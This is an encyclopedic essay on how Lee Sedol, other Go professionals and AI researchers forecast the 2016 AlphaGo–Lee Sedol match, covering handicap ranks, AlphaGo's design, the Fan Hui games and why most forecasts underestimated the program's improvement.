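# Predictions of the 2016 AlphaGo–Lee Sedol match by Go professionals and AI researchers

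## The match and what forecasters knew before it

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind (part of Google since 2014), played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the history of the game. AlphaGo won four games and Lee won one. Most of the Go professionals who commented beforehand had expected Lee to win, often easily. Lee at first expected to win 4–1 at worst, AFP reported in *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016).

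The forecasts were based on games that an earlier version of AlphaGo (AlphaGo Fan) had played in October 2015 against Fan Hui, the European champion. Anyone who could read a game record could use them to form a view of the program's strength. But nobody outside DeepMind had seen a game by the version that would play Lee in March (AlphaGo Lee). It had the same basic design, but DeepMind had spent five more months working on it.

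### Ranks, handicap stones and the distance from Fan to Lee

Go players state their strength as a grade. Amateurs start at about 25 kyu, count down to 1 kyu as they improve, and then count up from 1 dan, to a maximum of 8 dan in Japan. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan. Fan was a professional 2 dan, which made him a far better player than an amateur 2 dan. Japan's Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, calls the professional grades "incomparably stronger" than amateur ones.

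The other unit is the handicap stone. When the players are unequal, the weaker one starts with extra stones on the board, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap between them. Among amateurs, one grade is worth about one stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win half the time. Encyclopedia.pub puts each professional grade at much less, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone, which would make the seven steps from 2 dan to 9 dan worth about two stones. That is probably too low for Lee, because the scale stops at 9 dan and so gives the best players in the world the same grade as ordinary 9 dans.

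Lee had won 18 international titles. Demis Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said in a lecture at Oxford on 24 February that Lee was still among the top three players. Fan had turned professional in China at 16, later settled in Bordeaux as a Go teacher, and had won the European championship three years running. But Europe is a minor region in professional Go, and Fan ranked around 630th in the world. Hassabis said that, based on their ratings, Lee should beat Fan about 97 percent of the time, so a program could be clearly better than Fan and still much weaker than Lee.

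Handicap stones had also been the usual measure of Go programs' strength. Jon Diamond, then president of the British Go Association, traced the record in the association's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). In 2008 the program MoGo needed nine stones and a supercomputer to beat an 8 dan professional. In 2012 the program Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan, with five stones and then with four, and in 2013 it beat another top professional with three. Without a handicap, the best programs were still losing matches to strong amateurs. Zen lost 3–1 to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, in October 2015, the same month AlphaGo beat a professional without a handicap.

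### How AlphaGo worked

A typical Go position offers around 200 possible moves, so no computer can follow every line of play to its end. AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce the search. DeepMind trained the first, the policy network, to propose likely moves by imitating strong human players. According to *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement on Google's blog (Hassabis, 2016), this network trained on 30 million human moves and predicted the human move 57 percent of the time, against a previous record of 44 percent. It then played huge numbers of games against itself (self-play), adjusting its connections by trial and error, until the new version beat the original 80 percent of the time. DeepMind had the improved network play another 30 million games, took one position from each, and used those positions and the games' results to train the second network, the value network, to estimate who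 is winning. During a game, AlphaGo played the move that came out best in a Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations. The policy network limited the search to a handful of sensible moves at each branch. The value network evaluated the resulting positions, so the search did not have to run to the end of the game, and quick simulated playouts supplied a second estimate.

This design mattered for the forecasts because it could keep improving without stronger human teachers. Hassabis explained at Oxford that DeepMind kept versions of the program playing one another around the clock and used the results to estimate how strong the newest one was. Ratings from such a closed pool can drift, so every few months the company checked them against outside opponents: the commercial programs Zen and Crazy Stone in April 2015, Fan in October, and now Lee. He added that the October version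 had beaten the April version in every game. DeepMind could therefore track its program's strength continuously, with occasional outside checks, while the Go world had only the October match to judge from.

### The games against Fan Hui

DeepMind invited Fan to its London office for the week of 5 to 9 October 2015 and kept the match secret. Toby Manning, the British Go Association's treasurer, refereed and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before the company would tell him what the job was. He played the program before the match and lost by about 17 points, but he thought he saw a couple of elementary errors and was not convinced that it was of professional strength, as he recalled in the insert that Diamond introduced.

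Fan and AlphaGo played two games each day. In the morning game, each player had one hour and then three 30-second overtime periods. In the afternoon game they had only the overtime periods, so they had to make nearly every move within 30 seconds. AlphaGo won the formal morning series 5–0 and the informal afternoon series 3–2. Only the first formal game was decided by counting points, and AlphaGo won it narrowly, by 1.5 points according to Manning's report and 2.5 according to other records. Fan resigned the other four. In the third, he had what Manning considered a winning position but lost it with one overambitious move.

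Almost nobody involved had predicted this. Fan, the opponent, and Manning, the referee, had both thought Fan would win, as they said in *Nature* interviews reprinted in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Hassabis said DeepMind had been hoping to take at least one game. The match, AlphaGo's first against a professional, was played in secret, but all three had said publicly before the games in Seoul began that AlphaGo had exceeded their expectations.

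### From October to March

The news came out nearly four months later, with a paper in *Nature*. At a press conference in London the day before publication, Hassabis said that many researchers had thought a win over a top human was five or ten years away, according to Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*. The Seoul game results below come from Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log the company kept during the match.

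| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | The October version beats Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in informal ones |
| 27 January 2016 | *Nature* publishes the paper; DeepMind announces the Fan result and the match against Lee |
| 22 February | DeepMind announces the detailed conditions and holds a press conference |
| 8 March | Press conference in Seoul on the eve of the match; Lee lowers his forecast |
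| 9 March | Game 1: AlphaGo wins |
| 10 March | Game 2: AlphaGo wins |
| 12 March | Game 3: AlphaGo wins and has the match |
| 13 March | Game 4: Lee wins |
| 15 March | Game 5: AlphaGo wins, for a final score of 4–1 |

Outsiders had six weeks, from 27 January to 9 March, to make a forecast. The version of AlphaGo that played the recorded games was already out of date when they first saw the records.

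### What was public and what only DeepMind knew

By the end of February, anyone who cared to look could find the following:

- **The moves of the five formal games.** The British Go Association put them on its website, with comments by Manning, Fan and the Korean professional Hajin Lee. *Nature* also printed only the formal games, so the professionals who studied its records did not see the two that AlphaGo lost.
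- **The design.** The *Nature* paper described the networks, the training and the search.
- **Both scores.** The informal 3–2 was no secret. A post to a mailing list, math-fun's *computer go player kicks human butt*, gave it alongside the 5–0 before the Seoul match took place.
- **The conditions in Seoul.** Google DeepMind (2016) announced even games under Chinese rules, with 7.5 points of compensation for the player who moves second, and a prize of $1 million. Each side would have two hours and three 60-second overtime periods.

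Lee's supporters also took some comfort from the time limits. Lee would have twice as long as Fan had in the formal games, and Fan had said during the October match that he expected to do better with more time. But a program that searches can also use extra time.

DeepMind did not disclose the most important figure, the strength of the version that would play in March. At Oxford, two weeks before the first game, Hassabis showed where Fan, Lee and the October version stood on DeepMind's rating scale, but said the current figure was confidential until the match. After beating Fan, DeepMind had hired him as a consultant, and he had kept playing informal games against the program, but he could not disclose its strength either. The European Go Federation's *In the "aftermath" of AlphaGo* (2016) reports that when an interviewer asked him whether AlphaGo was still evolving, he answered "secret".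 He was not even allowed to say whether he had been in top form in October.

Some hints of AlphaGo's progress became public before the match. In mid-February, a post in the Go forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi* (2016) relayed a tweet from a scientific meeting. According to the tweet, professionals gave Lee 97 percent odds against AlphaGo, and Hassabis had replied that "Our internal tests are telling us something different". On the eve of the match, Fan told AFP that Lee would face a machine "much stronger than the one that played against me". Both men worked for the company promoting the match and neither gave a figure, so a sceptic could dismiss the remarks as publicity, but they were the only public statements about the March version from people who had seen it play.

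### The question every forecaster faced

In a comment that Google DeepMind circulated with its announcement of 22 February, Yoo Changhyuk, a 9 dan and head coach of the Korean national team, said Lee would easily beat AlphaGo if it was still at about the level it had shown against Fan. But nobody could be sure how much it had improved since then. Forecasters therefore had to estimate both how strong the program was in October and how much it had improved in the five months after that.

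The game records gave only limited evidence of AlphaGo's strength in October. Its five straight wins over Fan suggested a minimum level but showed little about how much stronger it might be. Hajin Lee, who reviewed four of the games for the British Go Association, thought that AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan, "but I couldn't tell by how much". DeepMind's own ratings put the October version about 200 points above Fan and at least 400 below Lee Sedol. Those ratings would have made that version a clear underdog in Seoul, which agreed with the view of professionals who said it was not good enough to beat him.

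The records of the five games did not help with the second estimate. Even someone who judged every move correctly could not tell from them how much another five months of training would improve AlphaGo. The public clues were the hints from Hassabis and Fan and the October version's clean sweep of its April predecessor, but none of them showed the size of the gain. DeepMind later put it at three to four handicap stones, based on games between the October and March versions.

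During the first game in Seoul, Michael Redmond, a 9 dan commentating in English, repeatedly remarked that AlphaGo was playing much more aggressively than it had against Fan. He was unsure whether the program had improved or was adjusting its style to a stronger opponent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues*.

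## What Lee Sedol predicted about his own match

Like other outsiders, Lee had to judge AlphaGo mainly from its games against Fan Hui, though few people were better placed to do so. He discussed the match several times between late January and 8 March and expected to win each time, but his predicted margin and some of his reasons changed.

### "At least this time"

Lee Sedol told Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, that he needed only about five minutes to accept the challenge. In *8 years later*, on Google's blog, Lee Sedol (2024) wrote that he had expected an easy victory and had thought of the match as a casual experiment. He realized how big it was only when it became public. He wrote this eight years after the match, but it fits what people reported at the time. In interviews reprinted by Scientific American, Hajin Lee, then secretary general of the International Go Federation, said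 Lee Sedol doubted the computer was as strong as he was.

In his first public forecast, Lee said he had heard that the program was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger", but he was "confident that I can win, at least this time". Google DeepMind included this statement in the announcement of 22 February, but the press was already quoting it by 5 February. Inverse's *Mere Mortal Thinks He Can Beat Google's A.I. at Ancient Game* places it after the news of Fan's defeat. So Lee was limiting his forecast to the March match from the start.

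### The forecast of 22 February

Lee said at a press conference in Seoul on 22 February that he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, according to Youkyung Lee's Associated Press report, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016). He said the October games showed that the program was still weaker than him, and that it had not had enough time to improve. But he thought that if AI kept advancing, the result would be "really hard to guess" in a year or two.

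The same day he told Sohn Suk-hee, the anchor of JTBC's evening news, that anything less than 5–0 would mean little. Even if he won 4–1, he said, DeepMind might be able to claim that it had in effect beaten him, or even humanity. Although he was describing what would count as success, not what he expected, the remark suggests that he saw 4–1 as the worst likely result. He had a point about how people would see a single loss, since no program had ever won an even game against a player of his rank. He also thought the time limits were balanced and would put both sides under pressure, but he did not argue, as some of his supporters did, that the longer games would help him.

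The next day, Yonhap published a similar forecast from Lee, that he would win 5–0 or at least 4–1. Lee accepted that DeepMind would have made many updates since October, but said that four or five months "isn't enough time to challenge me".

Lee never suggested that the press had exaggerated any of this. After winning the fourth game, he reminded reporters that he had predicted he would win every game or lose just one, as Lee Han-soo and Park Si-soo recorded in *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'*. That forecast makes sense only if he thought he was a heavy favourite in each game.

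### How far below him did he place AlphaGo?

The Associated Press published two versions of Lee's comparison between himself and AlphaGo. In the early version, which CTV News carried, Lee said the October match showed that the program was "a few levels lower" than him. In the later version, he said its ability was "slightly lower", and a note at the end attributes the change to a translator's correction. The difference matters because a player who is only slightly stronger than his opponent would not normally expect to win five games in a row.

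A Korean interview from early March helps to explain what he meant. Lee spoke to a reporter over dinner and a few drinks, having just returned from Shanghai. He had won three games in a row there in the Nongshim Cup, an international team event, before losing to Ke Jie of China. On 5 March a poster called Kirby copied parts of the article, with an English translation, into the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016).

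In that interview Lee said that, judging by the Fan games, he could give AlphaGo two stones and still win. But he had heard that the program was teaching itself by playing tens of thousands of games a month, so he had raised his estimate of its strength to *seon-baduk*, the smallest handicap in Go, worth about half a stone. The weaker player always takes Black and moves first, traditionally without any compensation for White. Lee explained that an opponent at *seon-baduk* was not of professional level and was someone he could toy with and would almost never lose to. Kirby translated the term as playing "evenly", which wrongly suggests Lee thought AlphaGo might be his equal.

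This does not prove which words Lee used on 22 February, since he was speaking on a different occasion. The corrected wording is the better evidence for that day, because the translator went back and changed it. But "slightly lower" should not be read as "nearly equal". By early March, at least, Lee put the October version about two stones below him and the current one about half a stone below, and he thought even half a stone made him almost certain to win.

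Lee was also more confident over dinner than he had been at the press conference. He now called 5–0 the natural result, 4–1 an upset and 3–2 a great misfortune. The setting was informal and he had just come back from a painful loss, so he may have been speaking more loosely than in front of cameras. But the remarks fit everything else he had said since January.

### His argument

Put together, Lee's statements up to 5 March amount to an argument with three premises:

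1. The games against Fan show a player clearly weaker than Lee.
2. A few months of further training would narrow the gap but not close it.
3. Top-level Go depends on intuition and feel, which a machine lacks.

He concluded that he would win in March, though perhaps not in a year or two.

He explained the point about intuition in the Korean interview, saying that games between top professionals contain "twists" and "shakes" that nobody can quantify, and that AlphaGo seemed to have neither the training nor the feel for them. Another poster in the thread took him to mean that a player who is behind upsets the balance of the game and makes it chaotic. It was reasonable for Lee in particular to rely on this, because he was famous for unconventional, complicated play.

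Lee's estimate of the October version fits DeepMind's own ratings fairly well, but he underestimated how much the program had improved since. Two stones without compensation are worth about a stone and a half, so moving AlphaGo from a two-stone handicap to *seon-baduk* implied about one stone of progress in five months. DeepMind later reported a gain of three to four stones. Games between versions of one program can overstate progress against human opponents, but even half that gain would have closed the gap Lee had estimated.

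Lee knew that AlphaGo had been training constantly since October, and he adjusted his estimate for that. He also thought that machines might eventually master Go. In the Korean interview, he said that playing AlphaGo in two years would be frightening, and that he would then want $3 million instead of $1 million. He correctly expected the program to keep improving but badly underestimated how fast it would.

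Lee's timetable is also slower than a projection from his own numbers. If AlphaGo had gained one stone in five months and was still half a stone behind, it would draw level in less than three months at the same rate. Lee expected that to take a year or two, so he must have thought progress would slow as the program approached the top, as it does for human players, who take years over the last steps. He never stated this assumption, though, and it would be unfair to treat a remark over dinner as a calculation.

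### What changed on 8 March

Lee lowered his forecast three days later, at the press conference on the eve of the match. Before he spoke, Hassabis explained to about 300 journalists how AlphaGo worked. Lee then said that he would probably not win 5–0, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. Hojoon Lee's report in the trade paper ETNews similarly states that Lee Sedol thought he was more likely than not to lose at least one game. Le Roux and Mollard (2016) reported for AFP in *Game over?* that Lee told reporters the program seemed to work "far more efficiently" than he had first thought and that he might not win by such a large margin.

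"I'm still confident I can win," he said of the match, adding that he had never thought about losing the first game, according to The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo*. His forecast had moved by about one game since 5 March, from treating a single loss as an upset to treating it as the more likely outcome.

The explanation of the algorithm shifted his view. He said a person might calculate 1,000 possible moves at most, while the computer considered millions and then narrowed them down. "I thought it can be a threat," he said. The narrowing was relevant to his point about intuition, because strong players rely on intuition to see which few moves are worth considering and to judge who is ahead without playing the position out. AlphaGo's two networks do something similar. Lee now thought the program could imitate human intuition "a little bit", although he still believed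 it would be hard for AI to match it.

In the Korean interview, Lee had said that he would probably make the same kind of errors against AlphaGo as he had against Ke, but that AlphaGo was not good enough to punish them. On 8 March he thought such errors might cost him the game. Reports differ on how much he was conceding. Yoon's *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m.* quotes him as saying that he might lose "a game" through a human mistake. Youkyung Lee's Associated Press report, *Go master* (2016), treats the same point as Lee Sedol's first admission that he might lose the match. Both readings are compatible with his other remarks that day. He accepted that he could lose, and said that AI would eventually defeat human players, but "at least not for now".

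Lee also said that playing a machine would be strange. He could read a human opponent's mood and energy, but this would feel like playing alone. He had been spending an hour or two a day imagining the games to get used to the idea. This worry was about his own play rather than AlphaGo's strength.

The explanation that changed his mind had been public since January, and Lee could have lowered his forecast then if someone had explained the *Nature* paper to him. Press reports of the presentation contain no measure of the March version's strength. Hassabis said that DeepMind had improved the algorithms since October and had not yet found the limit of the program's strength, but Lee did not give either point as a reason for his change of mind. He had become less sure that a machine must lack intuition, but there is no sign that he had changed the weakest part of his argument, his estimate of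 how much AlphaGo could improve in five months.

### His reaction to the first game

Lee resigned the first game on 9 March after about three and a half hours. "I'm in shock," he said at the press conference afterwards (Chouard, *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, *Nature*, 2016). He said an early mistake had weighed on him for the rest of the game. He had warned about this kind of human error the day before. AlphaGo's play also surprised him, according to DW's *Computer 1, human 0 in Go match* (2016), so his more cautious forecast had not prepared him for an opponent this strong.

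## What other Go professionals predicted from the Fan Hui games

Most of Lee's fellow professionals shared his confidence, and a few explained it in much more detail than he did, going through the October games move by move. Hassabis said in February that Go players gave AlphaGo less than a 5 percent chance, according to *Human vs Artificial intelligence* (Lee and Park, 2016). The forecasts professionals gave under their own names varied more than that figure suggests.

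### The forecasts and where they came from

The best-known forecasts appear on a sheet of comments that Google DeepMind attached to its announcement of 22 February. The company took Ke Jie's comment from the American Go E-Journal's *Chinese Professionals React to the Historic AlphaGo Win* (2016), a translation of a Chinese video programme. The comments by Gu Li, Shi Yue and Chou Chun-hsun, all 9-dan world champions, came from the European Go Federation's translation of a Chinese article.

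The company also shortened the statements, and in two cases it cut the forecast. It quoted only Chou's reflection on Go as culture and art. In his full statement, he said AlphaGo would "not stand a chance against Lee Sedol in March", though it should reach the level of top players by 2017. The company kept Shi's remark about using the program for training, but left out his judgement that AlphaGo was still well below the top players and improving so quickly that Lee would probably have a difficult opponent.

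For the Korean players, the sheet includes both the original comments and an English translation, which makes their predictions sound more certain. In Korean, Yoo Changhyuk said the match could be one-sided if AlphaGo played as it had in October, but that he could not easily predict the result because nobody knew how much the program had improved since then. The translation uses "will easily beat" and omits his remark about predicting the result. Kang Dongyun, who had just won the LG Cup, an international title, said in Korean that he suspected AlphaGo would end up at a disadvantage. In the translation, he thinks it "will ultimately lose".

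Two other early forecasts were not on the sheet. Yang Jaeho, secretary general of the Korea Baduk Association, made one in the British Go Association's *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a press release from the day the news broke. Myungwan Kim, a 9 dan, made the other in the American Go E-Journal's *Myungwan Kim 9P to Analyze Fan Hui-AlphaGo games this Friday* (2016). He then explained it in a long video commentary, which SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo "plays just like a human," says top ranked Go player* (2016) summarised.

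| Speaker | Published (2016) | Prediction for March | Stated reason | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hajin Lee | 27 January | 50 percent each | What she had heard about AlphaGo; her knowledge of Lee Sedol | None | Scientific American |
| Yang Jaeho | 27 January | Lee wins the match but may lose one or two games | Lee had never played a strong program | None | British Go Association |
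| Ke Jie | 29 January | Lee wins | None | None | American Go E-Journal |
| Myungwan Kim | 28 January to 1 February | Lee wins; AlphaGo would need a handicap | Weaknesses in the October games | Unless AlphaGo improves significantly | SiliconANGLE |
| Chou Chun-hsun | 11 February | AlphaGo has no chance | The five October games | None | European Go Federation |
| Chang Hao | 11 February | AlphaGo is no match for a top player | None | None, but he described its level at the time | European Go Federation |
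| Shi Yue | 11 February | A difficult opponent for Lee | Near professional level and improving fast | Depends on continued improvement | European Go Federation |
| Gu Li | 11 February | None; AI will beat humans "in the future" | None | None | European Go Federation |
| Lee Changho | 22 February | Lee Sedol wins "this time" | None | None | Google DeepMind |
| Kang Dongyun | 22 February | AlphaGo wins some games but loses the match | Big mistakes in standard sequences | None | Google DeepMind |
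| Yoo Changhyuk | 22 February | Lee wins easily | AlphaGo's level in October | Only if it has not improved much | Google DeepMind |

Nobody in the table favoured AlphaGo. Yang, Ke, Chou, Lee Changho and Kang unconditionally predicted a win for Lee Sedol, and they were wrong. Yoo was not strictly wrong, because his forecast was conditional and the condition did not hold. Kim's forecast was also conditional, but he said of an AlphaGo victory that "it's not going to happen", so he must have thought AlphaGo was very unlikely to improve enough to win.

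Some players who predicted a Lee win without conditions still expressed reservations. Kang said people were joking that Lee had earned the prize money for nothing, but that he himself would be afraid to play. Lee Changho reasoned that DeepMind would not have issued the challenge unless it thought it had a chance. A decade later, a Korean player exaggerated in Go Magic's *Chapter 1* by recalling that every Go player except Fan and the people at DeepMind had been sure Lee would win. Hajin Lee is the clearest other exception.

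She made two statements that appeared on the same day. After reviewing the game records, she told the British Go Association that she still doubted AlphaGo was strong enough for the world's top professionals. She gave even odds to *Nature*, saying she had heard more about the program and was amazed by its strength. It is not clear which statement came first. But the game records seem to have left her doubtful, and what she heard about the program led her to give even odds.

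Ke's forecast on the sheet has no score. Hyung Gu Lynn, a Korea scholar at the University of British Columbia, wrote during the match that Ke had predicted 5–0 or 4–1. Ke later admitted to expecting 5–0, according to Shine's *AlphaGo can't beat me, says Chinese Go grandmaster Ke Jie*. Lynn also quotes Iyama Yuta, Japan's top player, who called the results "frightening" after two games. There is no known forecast by Iyama from before the match.

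Jiang Zhujiu, another 9 dan, also spoke only after the first game. Zhu (2016) reported for the Chinese news site Ifeng that Jiang had thought AlphaGo might get its first win in game 5, because a computer needs time to learn. But AlphaGo could not learn from one game to the next in Seoul. According to *Part 4* (2016), a blog post on the predictions, Hassabis said that one game was too little data and that training a new version took four to six weeks.

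Luo Xihe, a 9 dan and former world champion, made the most extreme estimate. He calculated that he could give AlphaGo four stones and win. He had played more than 100 games against a version of the program Zen, giving it nine stones, and had won more than he lost. He had also read that AlphaGo won 70 percent of its games against the same program when giving it four stones.

The October result should have ruled out a four-stone handicap. AlphaGo had beaten Fan five times in a row, so anyone who could give AlphaGo four stones ought to be able to give Fan at least as many. But 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo*, a strong player's look back at the program, gives a traditional Japanese estimate that only about three stones separate the weakest professionals from the best. Luo probably misjudged AlphaGo because of his results against Zen. Diamond notes in his history of Go programs that people who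 learned a program's weaknesses could beat it at much larger handicaps than other players of their strength could, and Luo had had 100 games in which to learn Zen's weaknesses.

Apart from Luo, professionals judged the October version fairly accurately. According to Go Magic, they put it at about professional 5 dan and at least two stones below Lee. The American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol confident about upcoming match with AlphaGO* (2016) reported that by early March professionals broadly agreed that AlphaGo would have lost to a top professional in October. DeepMind's own ratings were consistent with this.

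### The surprise in October

AlphaGo had already proved a forecast wrong by beating Fan. Fan told the presenters of the Chinese programme that before those games he had been thinking about how to "torture/destroy" the program and how many handicap stones he could give it. Manning had also expected Fan to win, and told *Nature* that players thought computers were still about ten years from professional level.

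These expectations were sensible in the autumn of 2015, given the handicaps earlier programs had needed. Manning's test game had not helped him much, because he lost and could only guess how much stronger AlphaGo was.

Fan then tried to find the program's weakness during the match. He played the first game peacefully and lost it to a clever endgame move. He thought AlphaGo might be good only at the endgame, so he fought in the second game the next day, and he lost that too.

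AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui surprised others just as much. Chou had not expected a program to beat a professional before 2020, and Ke had thought a computer victory was at least ten years away. Diamond, who wrote one of the first Go programs in the 1970s, had expected it to take another five to ten years for a program to beat the top players. He changed his mind more than most professionals did, saying in the British Go Association's press release that such a win "may be imminent" and might well come in the Seoul match. Chou also brought his predicted date forward by several years, but still placed it after the match.

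### What professionals saw in the games

Kim went through the games in a live broadcast on 29 January. An Younggil, a Korean 8 dan, published his own analysis, and *Part 4* lists the weaknesses he found. The two agreed on most points, but An thought AlphaGo had trouble with one kind of fight that Kim thought it handled well.

Kim thought AlphaGo did not understand the value of sente, or the initiative, especially in the first game. A move has sente when the opponent has to answer it, so the player who made it is free to choose where to play next. Much of Go strategy is about keeping that freedom. A player with a weak sense of sente may answer threats that could wait, or may make threats too early, when the opponent's answer usually makes the opponent's position more solid. Diamond also noticed that AlphaGo sometimes played unnecessary forcing moves.

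The first game also contains evidence against this. According to Manning's report, AlphaGo made a large endgame gain in one corner while keeping the initiative, in a game it won by a point or two. Fan told the European Go Federation that he thought AlphaGo did know what sente was.

AlphaGo was still making puzzling forcing moves in March. In the second game it played an early peep, a move that threatens to cut two of the opponent's stones apart. Professionals often save a peep for later, because the natural reply joins the two stones and removes the weakness. 361points lists this peep among the moves that surprised people. AlphaGo won the game, but the result alone doesn't show whether the exchange was a loss too small to change the outcome or professionals had been too strict about such moves.

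Aji, literally "taste", is the potential that remains in a position that looks finished. A stone that the opponent has all but captured may still help a later attack nearby, so strong players avoid moves that remove such chances. An thought AlphaGo had no grasp of aji. That is hard to judge from a game record, because players preserve aji by leaving moves unplayed, and a critic can see only the moves that destroy it.

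Fan disagreed with An on this as well, and he later had more evidence. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, his commentary on a game the program played against itself shortly before the match, he points out places where AlphaGo exploits aji. DeepMind employed Fan and published the commentary, but two top professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, contributed analysis.

The game Lee won is the best evidence from March for An's view. Lee made the position very complicated and then found a surprising move. According to 361points, the move should not have worked, but AlphaGo answered it wrongly. AlphaGo may have missed what was latent in the position, or it may have miscalculated once the fight began.

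Kim and An both thought AlphaGo followed common patterns where the position called for something else. Over centuries, players have worked out corner sequences, called joseki, that give both sides a fair result. Knowing when to depart from them is much harder than knowing the sequences, because one that is fair in one corner can be bad when the stones elsewhere don't suit it. Kim added that AlphaGo could make very high-level moves but at the wrong time, which suggested to him that it did not understand them.

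Kang's complaint was almost the reverse, that AlphaGo made huge mistakes in the standard sequences. The second October game supports him. AlphaGo chose an old and complicated sequence that experts had come to regard as better for its opponent, then made a mistake in it. Fan missed the chance to cut off and capture six stones. Manning learned that the program had no joseki dictionary and worked such positions out from first principles, after training on human games. Kim and Kang could therefore both be right, because a program that has learned what people usually play may follow familiar sequences too readily and still make mistakes in a variation that requires one exact move.

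By March, the charge that AlphaGo merely copied had become very hard to defend. Several creative moves in the second game surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's log of the match. The most famous was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players normally make this move on the fourth line, because on the fifth it lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, which players traditionally considered too generous.

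A professional weighs each local move against everything else on the board. Kim thought AlphaGo struggled with this and made what he called "5-dan mistakes", probably meaning the mistakes of a strong amateur. In the fourth October game, for example, AlphaGo attacked a group of Fan's stones and built a wall in the process. Manning thought the attack might be good locally but was meaningless globally, because Fan was already strong in the area the wall faced. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the main error experts found in the October games was a lack of awareness of the entire board.

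There was a plausible technical reason for it. AlphaGo's networks analyse a position by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so, as *Part 4* suggests, they might be better at local shapes than at distant connections. But this explanation doesn't show how well more training or search could compensate for the problem.

In the first March game, spectators laughed at an early AlphaGo move that looked, locally, like a weak amateur's. They had judged it too locally, and 361points recalls that they stopped laughing as AlphaGo started a tough fight and later settled the game with a brilliant invasion. The same writer remembers AlphaGo answering one of Lee's invasions indirectly and on a large scale.

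Kim thought AlphaGo's strength might be reading, which in Go means working out a sequence of moves in one's head. He said that it "doesn't know fear" and pointed to a choice in the fifth game that many people would have been afraid to make.

According to a Go forum user's post on 29 January, An thought AlphaGo was strongest in the second half of the game. In the same thread, DrStraw (2016), in *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-*, found this unsurprising, because a computer has fewer possibilities to search when fewer moves remain. Another player, Charles Matthews, thought this was only part of the explanation. Late in the game, a professional can see an error worth a single point, so errors are harder to hide.

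The match in March confirmed this part of the analysis. After the first game, Jiang compared AlphaGo's play in the second half to that of Lee Changho, who was famous for his endgames. Jiang said he and others had expected AlphaGo to finish strongly, but had not expected it to survive that long against Lee Sedol.

Kim and An disagreed about how AlphaGo would handle ko. In a ko, the players could keep capturing and recapturing the same stone forever, so the rules make a player move elsewhere before taking it back. The two sides then take turns making threats elsewhere on the board, and the player who runs out of good threats loses the ko. Kim said AlphaGo was not afraid of this, while An expected it to have trouble with large and complicated kos. In the third game in March, Lee started a ko and AlphaGo handled it well. According to Wikipedia, An pointed to a moment during the ko when AlphaGo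 was able to play a big move elsewhere.

AlphaGo's clearest errors in March were in reading, which Kim had counted among its strengths. It answered Lee's surprise move wrongly in game 4, and in game 5 it overlooked a known tactical trick near the start and had to recover. A player who prepared using analyses of the October games would have expected to beat it through better strategy, but Lee's one win came from tactics.

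### What the records could not show

In his summary of the October games for the British Go Association, Diamond made two criticisms of AlphaGo. It sometimes played unnecessary forcing moves, and it played conservatively when confident of being ahead and aggressively when definitely behind. He saw no other obvious weakness, and he added that DeepMind might have fixed these two "by now". He did not otherwise consider the March version, and few of the professionals' analyses considered it at all.

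His second criticism also casts doubt on how others read the games. AlphaGo chose the move with the best estimated chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so with a safe lead it would give up points to make the win a little safer. To a professional, this looks like slack play. Kim described AlphaGo's style as gentle and rather slow, with "no fighting", and wondered whether it had learned from too many Japanese games. According to 361points, professionals took the softness as a sign of weakness.

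Manning had also considered that the apparent errors in his test game might have been safe play by a program that was ahead. The same doubt applies to any quiet move in a game that AlphaGo was winning, since it may have been the best move the program could find or only the safest of several good ones.

The critics had a stronger case when they pointed to mistakes at important moments, because a game record does show those. In the third October game, AlphaGo gave away a very large corner without getting enough in return, then made an invasion that Manning called "particularly crass". It was in real trouble, so safe play with a lead cannot explain the invasion. Fan then blundered, and was so upset afterwards that he had to go out for a walk. Lee would very probably have won from Fan's position before the blunder. This game and the missed chance in the second are the best support for the view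 that the October version would have lost to Lee.

But two bad positions in five games are little evidence of how well AlphaGo could play under sustained pressure. Fan's errors ended most of the games before AlphaGo could be tested that way. In February, some Koreans were already arguing that Fan was too weak to bring out AlphaGo's real level. Kang mentioned their view and replied that AlphaGo had shown plenty of strength anyway.

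The March games also left AlphaGo's strength partly unclear. All five ended in resignation, so none had a final score. Merlijn Kuin, a Dutch amateur 6 dan, regretted this in the European Go Federation's *AlphaGo and the future of go*. He would have liked Lee to try a more solid style in at least one game, to get a score and some idea of how strong the program was. According to 361points, many professionals who studied the match still thought Lee had lost mainly because he changed his style and misjudged his opponent.

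### Kim's criticism of self-play

Weaknesses in the October version could support a forecast for March only if they were likely to last, an assumption most professionals left unstated. Kim came closer than most to giving a reason for it when he criticised AlphaGo's learning from millions of games against itself as insular. If that was a real limitation, more training of the same kind might not have fixed the weaknesses he saw.

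This worry is reasonable. If both sides in a training game have the same blind spot, neither will exploit it, and the program gets no signal that it needs correcting. Human professionals avoid this by playing opponents with different ideas. Lee's win in game 4 fits the idea that AlphaGo still had some such blind spots, though it does not prove that self-play caused them.

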